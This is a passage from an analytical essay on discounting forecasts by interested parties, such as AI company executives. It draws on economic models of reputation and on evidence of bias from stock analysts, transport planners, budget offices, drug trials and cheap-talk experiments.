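Everything above concerns the executive's motives, but Ottaviani and Sørensen model an expert whose audience doubts her ability. In that model, a successful forecast raises her credibility, as most people would expect. Suppose everyone agrees that the executive is sincere, but they don't know whether she is well informed and right 80 percent of the time, or guessing and right half the time. If they start with a 0.9 probability that she is well informed, three misses lower it to 0.37, and three successes after that raise it to 0.70.

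When a company finally delivers on a promise, people who thought its executives were fooling themselves should therefore think better of their judgment. But people who thought the executives would have made the promise whether or not they believed it learn that the capability exists and almost nothing about the executives' honesty. This may partly explain why supporters and critics of AI companies draw such different conclusions from the same successful product.

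Worrying about one's reputation for ability can also distort forecasts. In the simplest version of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an expert whose evidence is right 80 percent of the time reports it honestly only when the audience's prior is between 20 and 80 percent. Suppose the prior is 10 percent and her evidence points to yes. She now thinks the claim is only about 31 percent likely, so the best way to look well informed is to say no. The audience then never hears about evidence that would have tripled its estimate. The executive's example, with its prior of 20 percent, is at the edge of the range for honest reporting.

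An expert may also have a reason to exaggerate her forecast instead of moving it toward the expected answer. Experts who know that they are good have more extreme beliefs than mediocre ones, so if her audience expects her to state her own best estimate, she can exaggerate it to seem good. Adding more experts doesn't change these incentives unless only the most impressive one wins a prize, in which case they may try to stand out from one another. Start-ups competing for the same investors are perhaps in that position.

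### Honest advisers who hold back

Sobel, and later Benabou and Laroque, assumed that a well-meaning adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether she would. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She cares about those subjects too, so she may recommend affirmative action anyway.

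The model has two rounds. In each, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser has evidence that is right with probability g. She sends a message, the decision-maker acts on it, and everyone then learns the true state. A good adviser wants the best decision. A bad one always wants the decision-maker to believe the state is 1, so she is a promoter whose "yes" is 1. Advisers have no reason to protect their reputations in the second round because it is the last, so good advisers tell the truth and bad ones say 1, as in the yes-or-no example. A good adviser wants to enter that round with a high r so that her advice will do more to improve the decision.

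In the first round, this wish can discourage honesty. In any equilibrium where messages carry information, bad advisers say 1 more often than good ones, so saying 1 lowers an adviser's reputation and saying 0 raises it, whichever turns out to be true. The same effect made a correct yes slightly harmful to the executive. A good adviser whose evidence points to 1 must choose between helping with this decision and staying credible for the next.

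Suppose g is 0.8, and the audience expects good advisers to be truthful and bad ones always to say 1. By Morris's formulas, an adviser with r at 0.9 would gain by hiding her evidence and saying 0 only if the second decision mattered about 85 times as much as the first. If r is 0.5, a ratio of about 12 is enough. An adviser under suspicion may therefore avoid saying something that sounds self-serving, to save her credibility for a more important decision, while a well-trusted adviser has less reason to do so.

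The audience will anticipate that good advisers sometimes say 0 against their evidence, so a 0 also becomes less informative. Morris shows that if good advisers care enough about their reputation, no equilibrium exists in which messages are informative. This weakens the earlier advice to react fully to a developer's no. A researcher who privately expects rapid progress but doesn't want to sound like a salesman may publish a later date than she believes, and readers who treat her caution as an admission against her interest will make their own estimates too late.

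In Morris's model, keeping track of reputations makes bad advisers restrain themselves and helps the audience learn which advisers are bad, but it also reduces honest advice. Any of these three effects can be the largest, depending on the circumstances, so Morris doesn't conclude that audiences should stop keeping track.

The result also depends on what kind of bad adviser the audience fears. Morris (1997), an earlier draft, compares several. If the alternative to an honest adviser is a well-informed enemy who wants the audience to be wrong, accurate reports build trust and honest advisers have every reason to make them. If the alternative is a sincere but badly informed person, an honest adviser has a reason to hold back only when her evidence is very surprising. If the alternative is a well-informed adviser who always pushes the same way, an honest adviser can have a reason to hide even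 an unsurprising truth. This last case seems to best describe what critics suspect of AI companies, which gain if people expect rapid progress whether or not it is coming.

Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputations. So a bold forecast isn't necessarily sincere, even from someone with no apparent stake.

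### Sudden collapse

In the examples so far, r falls in steps, but the audience's estimate changes smoothly with r. The audience's actions may change abruptly. For example, an investor either funds a data centre or doesn't, so a small loss of trust can change her decision.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives the example of a national leader who wants a firm to invest in her country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (worth 2 to the leader) if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is good, no investment if at least 75 percent sure it is bad, and a small one (worth 1) otherwise. The leader publicly commissions a report from the central bank. With some probability, called the bank's credibility, the bank carries out the report as announced. Otherwise the leader secretly chooses the report's contents.

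Suppose the bank's credibility is two thirds and the leader commissions a report designed to reveal whether the economy is good or bad. The firm hears "good" whenever the economy is good, and also in the one third of bad cases where the leader interferes. A "good" report should therefore make the firm exactly 75 percent sure that the economy is good, which is just enough for a large investment. Average investment is 4/3. If credibility falls even slightly below two thirds, no report can make the firm 75 percent sure. The leader can then do no better than tell the firm nothing, and average investment drops from 4/3 to 1.

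They proved that such collapses can occur, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever the sender would benefit from committing to an honest report. The collapses rarely begin from full credibility, so a fully trusted institution can usually survive a small doubt. An institution that has already lost some trust may be close to a collapse without anyone noticing, because the audience keeps doing what the institution wants until the collapse happens.

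Lower credibility can also help the audience. When the bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. At a credibility of two thirds, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Something similar could happen if sceptical investors forced an AI developer to replace a confident statement with detailed test results. The developer would have to be able to commit publicly to a testing method, and the audience would have to know roughly how likely interference is. Credibility in this model is a fixed number that everybody knows. The collapse comes from comparing a slightly stronger institution with a slightly weaker one, and the model doesn't cover how an institution moves from one state to the other.

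### Does a distrusted source lie more?

Câmara, Jia and Raffiee (2022), in *Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations*, describe a "reputation trap" in which lost trust could perpetuate itself. An adviser knows whether a job candidate is any good and gains personally if a firm hires the candidate. The adviser's reputation falls if the hire turns out badly. Câmara and colleagues assume that a lie hurts an adviser more when the adviser's reputation is high, because reputations are slow to build and quick to lose. Advisers with poor reputations therefore have little to lose and lie more, which tends to make their reputations worse, while those with good reputations lie less and tend to see theirs improve.

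If developers behave this way, the audience should lower its trust by more than the record alone suggests, since a company with a poor record will also be less careful in future. Mathevet and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their model has a sender, such as a health agency that wants the public to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. The sender tells the truth more often when its reputation is low, because it then has more to gain by improving it. Once its reputation is very high, further improvement is worth little, so the sender is certain to lie, and the public still believes it. As anecdotal support, they cite Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which both came when the companies were at the height of their popularity.

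The models disagree about how much a sender loses by telling one more lie. Câmara and colleagues assume that a trusted adviser loses more than a distrusted one. Mathevet and colleagues derive the loss from what the audience learns and what the sender can still earn, though partly by computation and for the equilibrium that is best for the sender. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether a discredited AI company will become more careful or less. Câmara and colleagues also found that advisers lie less to firms with good alternative candidates, because a lie is then less likely to get their own candidate hired. For the same reason, investors who have other sources of information about AI might hear fewer exaggerations.

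### Misses that nobody records

All of these calculations assume that the audience notices when a forecast fails. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, asked what happens when it often doesn't. A seller lists refurbished phones and has a public score, which buyers take to be her honesty rate. If she admits that a phone is poor, the admission always goes on her record. If she passes off a poor phone as a good one, it goes on her record only if somebody detects it. After each phone, whether or not it sells, the score changes by the rule

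new score = (1 − ρ) × old score + ρ × λ

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the score moves. λ is 1 if the seller admitted a defect and 0 if somebody caught a misrepresentation. Otherwise λ equals the old score, so nothing changes. Good phones and undetected lies both leave the score where it was.

Let u be the share of poor phones that she misrepresents and d the probability that somebody detects a misrepresentation. The score then settles around

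(1 − u) / (1 − u + du)

which is the share of honest admissions among the events that reached the record. If she lies about half of her poor phones and 30 percent of the lies come to light, her score settles at 77 percent, although her true honesty rate is 50. If every lie came to light, the score would be accurate. The gap is widest when u is 1/(1 + √d). With 30 percent detection, that is a seller who lies about 65 percent of her poor phones and has a score of 65 percent, when she is honest only 35 percent of the time.

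Buyers who know the detection rate, d, can correct the seller's inflated score. If the score is s, the true rate of lying is (1 − s)/(1 − (1 − d)s). When d is 0.3, a score of 77 percent implies that the seller lied half the time. When d is 0.6, the same score implies that she lied only a third of the time. An audience that suspects it has missed some failures, but doesn't know the detection rate, therefore cannot tell how far to lower the score. With illustrative parameters that include 30 percent detection, the seller makes a sale in 42 percent of periods if buyers take her score at face value and in 30 percent if they correct it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that the difference between these rates is all she gains from managing her score. If buyers correct the score, she does best either always to tell the truth or always to lie.

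In the same model, when the score adjusts slowly, a seller who builds up trust and then exploits it, as Sobel's adviser does, does no better than one who stays at a single level of credibility. An exception is seasonal demand, when sellers do better by repeating this cycle. An AI company that needs trust most during a funding round might be in that position, though the buyers in the model follow a fixed rule and real investors may learn from experience.

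Forecasts from AI developers seem likely to have the same problem as the phones. Suppose a company makes twenty forecasts and ten come true. It advertises the ten successes, and journalists remember three of the failures. The visible record is then ten out of thirteen, or 77 percent, the same as the seller's score. The bias can also go the other way. If critics collected all ten failures and the public remembered only five successes, the visible record would be five out of fifteen, or 33 percent. This may well happen to a very famous forecaster, because a spectacular miss is a better story than a modest forecast that came true.

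Deadlines bias a forecaster's record even if everyone has a perfect memory. A prediction that something will happen within five years can succeed in the first year but cannot fail until the fifth. A developer might make ten such forecasts on the same day, of which five come true, one each year, and five fail. Its record would show three successes and no failures after three years, but five of each after five years. A fair comparison counts forecasts only once their deadlines have passed, even if they came true early. By that rule, a developer that makes only distant forecasts has no record until those deadlines pass, so its credibility should stay roughly where it started, however accurate its forecasts are.

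In the yes-or-no model, the audience can learn something before the deadlines, because a yes is itself evidence. If the executive says yes to three unrelated claims, and a sceptical audience gives each a 20 percent chance, r falls from 0.9 to 0.23 before any of them comes due. The size of the fall depends heavily on the audience's own opinion of the claims. An enthusiast who gave each a 60 percent chance would lower r only to 0.61. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same three statements, but they now disagree about the executive's honesty as well as about AI. If the sceptic's prior was wrong, she has lowered her trust in an honest source because it knew something she didn't.

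### Passing a calibration test and still misleading people

A long record of probability forecasts might avoid these difficulties, because anyone can check whether the forecasts are calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies how far an expert can mislead an audience that applies this test. The audience takes her forecasts at face value as long as she passes, and if she fails, it ignores them until she passes again.

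In one example, each day has an 80 percent chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain after a rainy day and 20 percent after a dry one. A forecaster who always says 100 or 0 percent fails the test, because rain doesn't always follow rain. But one who says only 60 or 40 percent can pass, even though she leaves out much of what she knows. Over the ten days in the example, she says 60 percent five times and it rains on three of those days, so her forecasts are right on average.

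Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, the test allows exactly this kind of blurring. The expert can merge cases that she knows to be different, as long as she announces their true average, and she can choose which cases to merge to get the decisions she wants. As an invented example, suppose a developer knows that ten of its projects have a 90 percent chance of success and another ten have a 30 percent chance. Its investors fund anything with at least a 60 percent chance. If the developer is candid, they fund ten projects. If it gives every project a 60 percent chance, they fund all twenty. About twelve will succeed, so the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated.

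Passing the test does not prove that the expert knows anything, either. Jain and Perchet draw on an earlier result that someone who knows nothing about the process can still produce calibrated forecasts by adjusting them to past outcomes. An expert who does know the process can profit more from blurring.

The test still rules out the steady exaggeration that people most often suspect in AI developers, since a company that kept saying 90 percent about things that happened 60 percent of the time would fail. An audience that follows calibrated forecasts also does at least as well, in the long run, as it would have by sticking to any single course of action. These guarantees depend on a long series of forecasts and a large enough penalty for failing. Neither condition holds for an executive with three resolved forecasts and a funding round next month.

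## How biased have interested forecasters been in other fields?

No AI developer has a long series of resolved forecasts, but some other interested parties do. Stock analysts, railway planners and government budget offices have made hundreds or thousands of predictions that researchers have compared with what happened. An audience could use these forecasters' average errors to estimate an AI developer's bias, if the fields are similar enough.

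### Analysts whose bank sold the shares

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank underwrites the sale, setting the price and finding buyers for a fee. The same bank often employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. Favourable advice pleases the company, which may then hire the bank again. In the 1990s, analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't. A Morgan Stanley memo that the Wall Street Journal reported in 1992 stated the policy: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

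*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Within a year, these companies had received 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 from the lead underwriter's own analysts and 102 from analysts elsewhere. Over the next twelve months, the underwriters' picks returned on average 5.3 percentage points less than shares of companies of similar size, while the other analysts' picks returned 13.1 points more. The 18.4-point gap was still 15.5 points after adjusting for each company's size, industry and time on the market.

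Of the 14 brokers in the study, 12 did better with companies they hadn't underwritten than with companies they had, so incompetence doesn't explain the gap. The shares that underwriters recommended had fallen by an average of 1.6 percent over the previous 30 trading days, while other analysts' picks had risen by 4.1 percent.

The longer-run results suggest how informative an underwriter's recommendation was. The table shows returns relative to companies of similar size, measured from the original offer price.

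| Who said "buy" in the first year | Companies | Average two-year return | Median two-year return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 191 | −2% | −37% |
| Only the underwriter | 63 | −18% | −52% |
| The underwriter and others | 41 | +34% | −9% |
| Only others | 44 | +45% | +23% |

Companies that only their own underwriter recommended did no better than companies that nobody recommended. After adjusting for size and industry, Michaely and Womack found that an outsider's recommendation was associated with a return about 30 percentage points higher, while the underwriter's made no detectable difference. In the yes-or-no model, the underwriter's yes had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The sample is too small, and the returns too varied, to rule out a modest effect from the underwriter's recommendation. In the year after a recommendation, 41 percent of the underwriters' picks beat comparable shares,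 compared with 51 percent of the outsiders' picks.

Underwriters examine a company closely before selling its shares, so their analysts may well have known more than outsiders, but investors couldn't tell that from the recommendations. The analysts may also have been sincere, because a company tends to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it. The same kind of selection makes founders of AI companies too optimistic. Michaely and Womack asked 31 finance professionals whether this selection or a conflict of interest explained the analysts' bias. Of the 26 who replied, 23 blamed the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, whose answer went against their own industry's interest. But these are opinions about motives, and the return data fit either explanation.

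### Short forecasts and long ones

In *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality*, Agrawal and Chen (2012) measured analysts' conflicts of interest by the shares of their employer's revenue that came from investment banking and from brokerage (commissions on trades). One analyst's forecasts hardly affect those shares, so the measure avoids the problem of companies choosing banks whose analysts already favor them. The data covered about 3,000 analysts at 163 firms between 1994 and early 2003, with more than 170,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings and more than 38,000 of earnings growth over the next three to five years.

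The size of analysts' conflicts of interest was unrelated to the bias or accuracy of their quarterly earnings forecasts, even for technology companies or during the late-1990s boom. But analysts at firms that relied more on brokerage made more optimistic forecasts of long-term growth. Optimism helps these firms generate trades because anyone can buy a share after good news, while most investors can sell after bad news only if they already own it.

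Agrawal and Chen suggest that analysts bias their forecasts less when an error would soon show, because they want to protect their reputations. The conflicted analysts' quarterly forecasts were no less accurate than other analysts', which is evidence against another explanation, that biases in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. Companies like to beat the quarterly forecast, so an analyst who wants their business has a reason to forecast too low as well as too high, but errors in both directions would still have reduced accuracy. The pattern supports Sobel's warning that accuracy in small forecasts is weak evidence of honesty in large ones.

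Conflicted analysts were sometimes better informed than independent ones. *Independent Analysts' Estimates of Firm Value* cites two studies in which independent analysts forecast earnings less accurately than analysts at investment banks. Banks can pay for better analysts and more research. An investor who ignored every conflicted source to avoid bad "buy" recommendations would also have missed some of the best short-term forecasts.

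In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (2008), Agrawal and Chen found that analysts with larger conflicts made more positive recommendations, particularly during the late-1990s bubble. Yet when heavily conflicted analysts changed a recommendation, the shares did no worse over the following year than when other analysts did so. This seems to contradict Michaely and Womack, but they looked at banks recommending their own newly listed clients, where the conflict is most direct. Agrawal and Chen's measure of conflict, based on a whole firm's revenue, combines those cases with thousands of recommendations in which the analyst had no particular company to please.

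### What the 2003 settlement changed

In 2003, ten large American brokers settled charges that their investment bankers had pressed analysts to publish misleading research. Two more settled in 2004. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, puts the first ten firms' penalties and other payments at more than $1.4 billion. The settlement required the firms to separate research from investment banking, so that bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay. Regulators also adopted industry-wide rules, which were weaker than the settlement in some respects and stricter in others.

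This gave researchers two groups of banks to compare. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study by Larocque, Corwin and Stegemoller that compared each analyst's rating of a share with the median rating of all analysts who covered it, from 1998 to 2009. Before the settlement, analysts whose bank did business with the company gave higher ratings than other analysts, both at the twelve banks and elsewhere. Afterwards, this difference fell by as much as 81 percent at the twelve banks and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other large banks, even though the industry-wide rules applied to them.

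The improvement at the twelve banks came partly from turnover. Analysts who had worked there before the settlement kept some of their bias, while their replacements showed none. Larocque takes this as a sign that the banks changed their culture, hiring or training. The banks had also been through a public scandal, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new rules from that of punishment and exposure.

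Subtracting the bias measured in 2000 from the banks' 2009 forecasts would have been about right for the unpunished banks but wrong for the punished ones.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, also found improvement, with optimistic recommendations becoming rarer and more informative. The benefits may have been uneven. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study, twenty years after the settlement, that found recommendations had improved for institutional investors but not for small ones.

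In December 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, agreed to end the settlement's remaining special requirements (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court has since approved the change. The rules of FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, now apply instead. FINRA's head, Robert Cook, argues in *Time to Move On* that those rules cover more than 250 other firms, and he cites a 2014 share sale in which analysts at several settlement firms broke the rules anyway. Cook is defending his own organization's work, and Larocque judged earlier industry-wide rules largely ineffective. But FINRA has strengthened the rules since then, so her result doesn't show whether the bias will come back.

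### Builders of railways, bridges and roads

Forecasts by promoters of large projects are easier to check, because predicted cost or traffic can be compared directly with the result. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* gives figures for several hundred transport projects, with costs excluding inflation.

| What planners forecast | Projects | Average result compared with forecast | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
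|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of rail lines | 58 | 45% higher | 38 |
| Cost of bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% higher | 62 |
| Cost of roads | 167 | 20% higher | 30 |
| Rail passengers | 25 | 51% lower | 28 |
| Road traffic | 183 | 10% higher | 44 |

A rail line with the average cost overrun and the average ridership shortfall would cost about three times as much per passenger as its planners had promised. Costs overran in about nine out of ten projects, and the overruns did not shrink over the 70 years of data. An average error this persistent is worth correcting for, and the lack of improvement is one reason Flyvbjerg suspects that many of the cost forecasts were deliberately low.

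But correcting for the average overrun leaves a great deal of uncertainty. For bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation is almost twice the average overrun of 34 percent, so a city that adds 34 percent to the estimate for a new bridge could still badly overestimate or underestimate the cost.

Road promoters gain from high traffic forecasts, much as railway promoters gain from high passenger forecasts, yet traffic on the average road turned out higher than forecast. Perhaps governments build roads where congestion already exists, so planners have less need to exaggerate. Whatever the reason, the audience could not have inferred the direction of the bias from the promoters' motive and had to compare past forecasts with actual traffic.

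Promoters surely knew more than outsiders about their own sites and contracts. But their projects overran so consistently that an outsider who knew only how earlier projects had turned out could have improved on the promoters' published estimates.

### Government budgets

Governments gain from optimistic budget forecasts because they can put off raising taxes or cutting spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) found that official forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average. Budget balances fell short of forecasts made one year ahead by an average of 0.2 percent of GDP, two years ahead by 0.8 percent and three years ahead by 1.5 percent, according to de Rugy's chart of Frankel's figures in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*.

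Anyone who used the three-year bias to correct a one-year forecast would therefore subtract more than seven times the right amount. The bias was also larger in booms, when officials tended to assume that good times would last. A single number could not correct all these forecasts, but a correction that varied with the forecast's horizon and the state of the economy might have worked fairly well.

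Some of the measured bias may be bad luck. The data mostly cover 1999 to 2011, and a recession hit most of the 33 countries at once in 2008 and 2009. Forecasts made before it would have looked optimistic even if nobody had skewed them. Because many of the errors share this cause, they are weaker evidence of bias than independent errors would be.

Europe's budget rules provide better evidence of motive. The Stability and Growth Pact is meant to keep deficits below 3 percent of GDP, which gives governments over the limit a reason to forecast that they will soon meet it. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro countries that broke the limit kept forecasting that their deficits would soon fall below it, and that the rule made over-optimism worse.

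Since 2000, independent expert panels, rather than politicians, have estimated the long-run trends behind Chile's budget. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms, and that the country ran surpluses during the expansion of 2002 to 2007. Chile is only one case, and a government willing to give up control of its forecasts may already have been unusually careful. Its experience is still a useful contrast to the European rule, which left forecasting to the same people and raised the stakes for them.

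We can't tell from this evidence whether officials knew more than private economists. A budget office that sees tax receipts early could be better informed and still publish a forecast that is too high.

### Drug and device studies

Industry-funded medical research differs from these cases because a trial reports a finding, not a forecast, so there is no later outcome to check it against. Researchers instead look for bias by comparing studies that a manufacturer paid for with studies that it didn't.

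*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarizes the best-known comparison, the Cochrane Collaboration's review of 48 papers. Cochrane is a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to report that a drug or device worked, less likely to find harms and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.

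This difference doesn't directly measure bias. Suppose independent researchers are as reliable as the honest reporter (right 80 percent of the time) and half the drugs they test work. Then 50 percent of their studies will be favourable. If 68 percent of a company's studies are favourable, the company might be entirely honest but test only promising drugs, 80 percent of which work. Or it might test the same mix as the independent researchers and behave as a promoter 36 percent of the time. The gap is 18 points in both cases, but readers should discount the company's results only in the second.

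*Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* published in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data independently of the sponsor and its contractors in only one of these trials. A sponsor therefore usually knows more than its readers, and it has more opportunity to choose what they see. Readers of an AI developer's own test results are in a similar position.

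### Reference-class forecasting

Planners can use such records to correct a new forecast. The method, known as reference-class forecasting, is a formal version of the outside view that Kahneman's curriculum team neglected. As Flyvbjerg describes it, the forecaster picks a group of similar past projects, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and then decides where the new project belongs in that distribution.

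Imagine ten comparable railways that cost 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 55, 60, 80 and 120 percent more than forecast. If the planners of an eleventh estimate 100 million dollars, the middle of the group suggests a cost of about 145 million. A city that wants to be fairly sure of having enough money should set aside 160 million, which would have been sufficient for eight of the ten. The average alone couldn't have told it how much more to reserve. (The British government has published official uplifts on this principle.)

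The method doesn't require anyone to decide whether the planners are lying or sincerely optimistic, because the record of past projects already includes both kinds of error. But the result depends heavily on which past projects are used for comparison. A tramway that runs along a street might belong with railways, whose costs overran by 45 percent on average, or with roads, whose costs overran by 20 percent. With too narrow a group, a few unusual projects determine the correction, but widening it too far brings in many that aren't comparable.

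### Borrowing these figures for AI

The second developer in the worked examples shows how much a reference class could help. He forecast 3 years, and his record suggested a bias of 4 years, a figure that could easily be wrong by 3. Suppose the audience also has good records for many similar forecasters, whose biases average 2 years with a standard deviation of 2. It should then combine the two sources, giving his own record a weight of 4/(4 + 9), or 31 percent. His estimated bias falls to 2.6 years, with an uncertainty of about 1.7. His forecast now deserves more weight, and the audience's estimate drops from the 9.0 years in the worked example to 7.8.

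That result assumes that he resembles the group. If the audience thinks AI developers could easily differ from the group by 6 years, his own record gets 80 percent of the weight and the estimate is 8.7 years, almost the same as before. Hundreds of old cases therefore help only as far as the audience is confident that they apply to AI, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

These measurements don't convert neatly into years of delay. Applying a 45 percent overrun to the first executive's three-year forecast gives about 4.4 years, while adding her own average delay of two years gives 5. For a ten-year forecast, the same adjustments give 14.5 and 12 years. We can't tell from her three late forecasts whether her delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast or stay the same. An analyst's rating or a shortfall in percent of GDP has no obvious equivalent in years.

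Most of the rail, bridge and road figures also come from completed projects. Engineers know that tunnels can be built, but a forecast AI capability might never arrive, or might arrive in a form that nobody agrees on. Delays in completed projects therefore understate the expected delay for an AI capability, as the executive's own record does.

Rapid technological change could push the error the other way. Overruns stayed roughly constant over 70 years partly because rail and road building changed slowly. Todd found company leaders only slightly too early during a period of fast AI progress, so correcting their dates by as much as railway forecasts need could have made them less accurate. A single unexpected breakthrough or obstacle would also affect every developer's forecasts at once, as the recession affected budget forecasts, so even fifty resolved forecasts from AI companies might amount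 to only a few independent observations.

The patterns of bias probably apply to AI forecasts better than the numbers do. Analysts and budget offices were both more biased in longer-range forecasts and during booms. An audience therefore has reason to be more suspicious of a ten-year AI forecast than of one for next quarter, and more suspicious of forecasts that companies make while investors are enthusiastic. The settlement also suggests that a developer's past bias becomes a poor guide to its current bias once exaggeration starts to hurt it.

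Researchers could also reuse Michaely and Womack's most convincing test, which compared each broker's advice about its own clients with its advice about other brokers' clients. If AI companies published dated forecasts about both their own and their rivals' systems, a consistent difference in accuracy would be evidence of bias, even when progress surprised the whole industry.

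## Do audiences discount interested sources correctly?

People often adjust for a source's interest, but they tend to adjust by the wrong amount. Individual investors, and students playing clients, mostly discounted too little. Doctors who read industry-funded trials may have discounted too much. None of them were judging AI developers, so applying these results to AI forecasts involves some guesswork.

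### Investors and analysts

Analysts' recommendations lean toward "buy", especially when the analyst's own bank has underwritten the company's shares. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) examined whether investors allowed for this bias. They matched recommendations to New York Stock Exchange trades from February 1994 to July 2001, attributing trades under $20,000 to individuals and those over $50,000 to institutions, and ignoring those in between. They then measured whether buyers or sellers were in more of a hurry to trade the company's shares than usual on the day of each recommendation and the next trading day.

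| An analyst with no underwriting tie says | Institutions | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | Did not react significantly | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | Did not react |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Institutional investors behaved as if each stock recommendation were one step lower, while individual investors took it literally. Analysts whose bank had an underwriting tie to the company gave ratings about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. Institutions discounted these analysts' "buy" and "strong buy" recommendations further, but individuals did not adjust for the tie.

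Individual investors might not have known which banks had underwritten which companies. That would explain why they treated the two groups of analysts alike, but not why they took either group's recommendations literally. Fewer than 5 percent of all recommendations were to sell, so anyone who tracked them could have noticed the general optimism. Some brokers never underwrote anything and were easy to identify as independent. Their ratings were the least inflated, but individual investors showed no unusual response to them.

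A portfolio that literally followed the recommendations of analysts with underwriting ties trailed the market by 17.8 percent over a year, compared with 4.5 percent for one that followed other analysts. Competition didn't help, since analysts with ties inflated their ratings more when more analysts covered the same company.

Institutions may have reacted less to good news partly because they already knew it. But this doesn't explain why they sold when an analyst said "hold". Most of that selling followed downgrades from "buy" or "strong buy", and institutions barely reacted to upgrades to "hold". They therefore seem to have responded to changes in an analyst's opinion as well as to the rating. This makes sense when a source is biased, because a constant bias cancels out when you compare two of its statements. If an AI executive who has said "three years" since last spring now says "five",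 the audience can learn something from the change even if it doesn't know how optimistic she usually is.

### When the motive is obvious

Individual investors may not have thought about analysts' motives. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) describes an experiment in which the motive was obvious to every player. Students played in pairs. The sender saw a number picked at random from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned the most by choosing the true number. Senders earned the most if the receiver chose the true number plus a fixed amount. Both players knew this amount. No two students were paired more than once, so they couldn't build reputations with each other.

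With a fixed amount of 4, theory predicts that the messages will be uninformative. If receivers believed them, senders would exaggerate by 4. Receivers would then subtract 4, senders would exaggerate more, and so on until the messages meant nothing. Receivers should therefore ignore the message and choose 5, the middle number. In the 580 rounds students played with this amount, the correlation between messages and receivers' choices was 0.54 instead of the predicted zero.

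Some of this trust was justified, because senders were more honest than the theory predicts. The correlation between the true numbers and the senders' messages was 0.39. But receivers trusted the messages too much. Someone who ignored the messages and always chose 5 would have earned about 71.6 points a round, while the average receiver earned 65.8. One group played 31 rounds without clearly improving.

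Ignoring the messages wasn't the best strategy either. When a sender said "5", the true number averaged 3.25. A receiver who believed the message and one who ignored it would both choose 5 and earn about 70 points on average. Choosing 3 would have earned about 80. As with the late executive in the first section, the best response was to adjust the claim and keep using it.

Some receivers overcorrected. They heard "7" from a truthful sender, subtracted 4 and chose 3. Senders varied widely in honesty, so any fixed correction was too large for some and too small for others.

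Students did respond to the size of the conflict. When the fixed amount was only 0.5, the correlation between messages and choices was 0.97. Minozzi and Woon (2025) report in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* that 25 years of similar experiments support the general pattern that less information gets through as interests diverge, but give little support to the theory's exact predictions. Hsieh and Wang (2016) found in *Cheap Talk Games* that Taiwanese students also communicated more than the theory predicts, though they came closer to its predictions in a simpler version with three numbers instead of five.

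The excess trust may not last when the audience hears from several sources whose motives it doesn't know. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports an experiment in which two senders with private motives sent messages to the same receiver. The senders exaggerated more as the game went on, and communication broke down. AI companies that compete for the same investors might follow the same pattern, although they have names and track records, which the senders lacked.

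### When wanting to be believed leads to lies

People can also miss a motive because it looks like a reason to be honest. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2023) asked American social media users about politically charged facts, such as whether immigrants commit more crime than US citizens. Senders learned the correct answer and chose whether to send that answer or the false one to a receiver, who rated how likely the message was to be true. Thaler paid some senders more when receivers rated their messages as more likely to be true.

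Tying senders' pay to the ratings made them less truthful. They sent false messages about 29 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for other senders. The increase came from cases in which the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's political party. Senders expected receivers to believe whatever suited their politics, so they sent messages that did. In a further experiment, most senders were willing to pay to learn a receiver's party on political questions, and they used the information to send more false messages.

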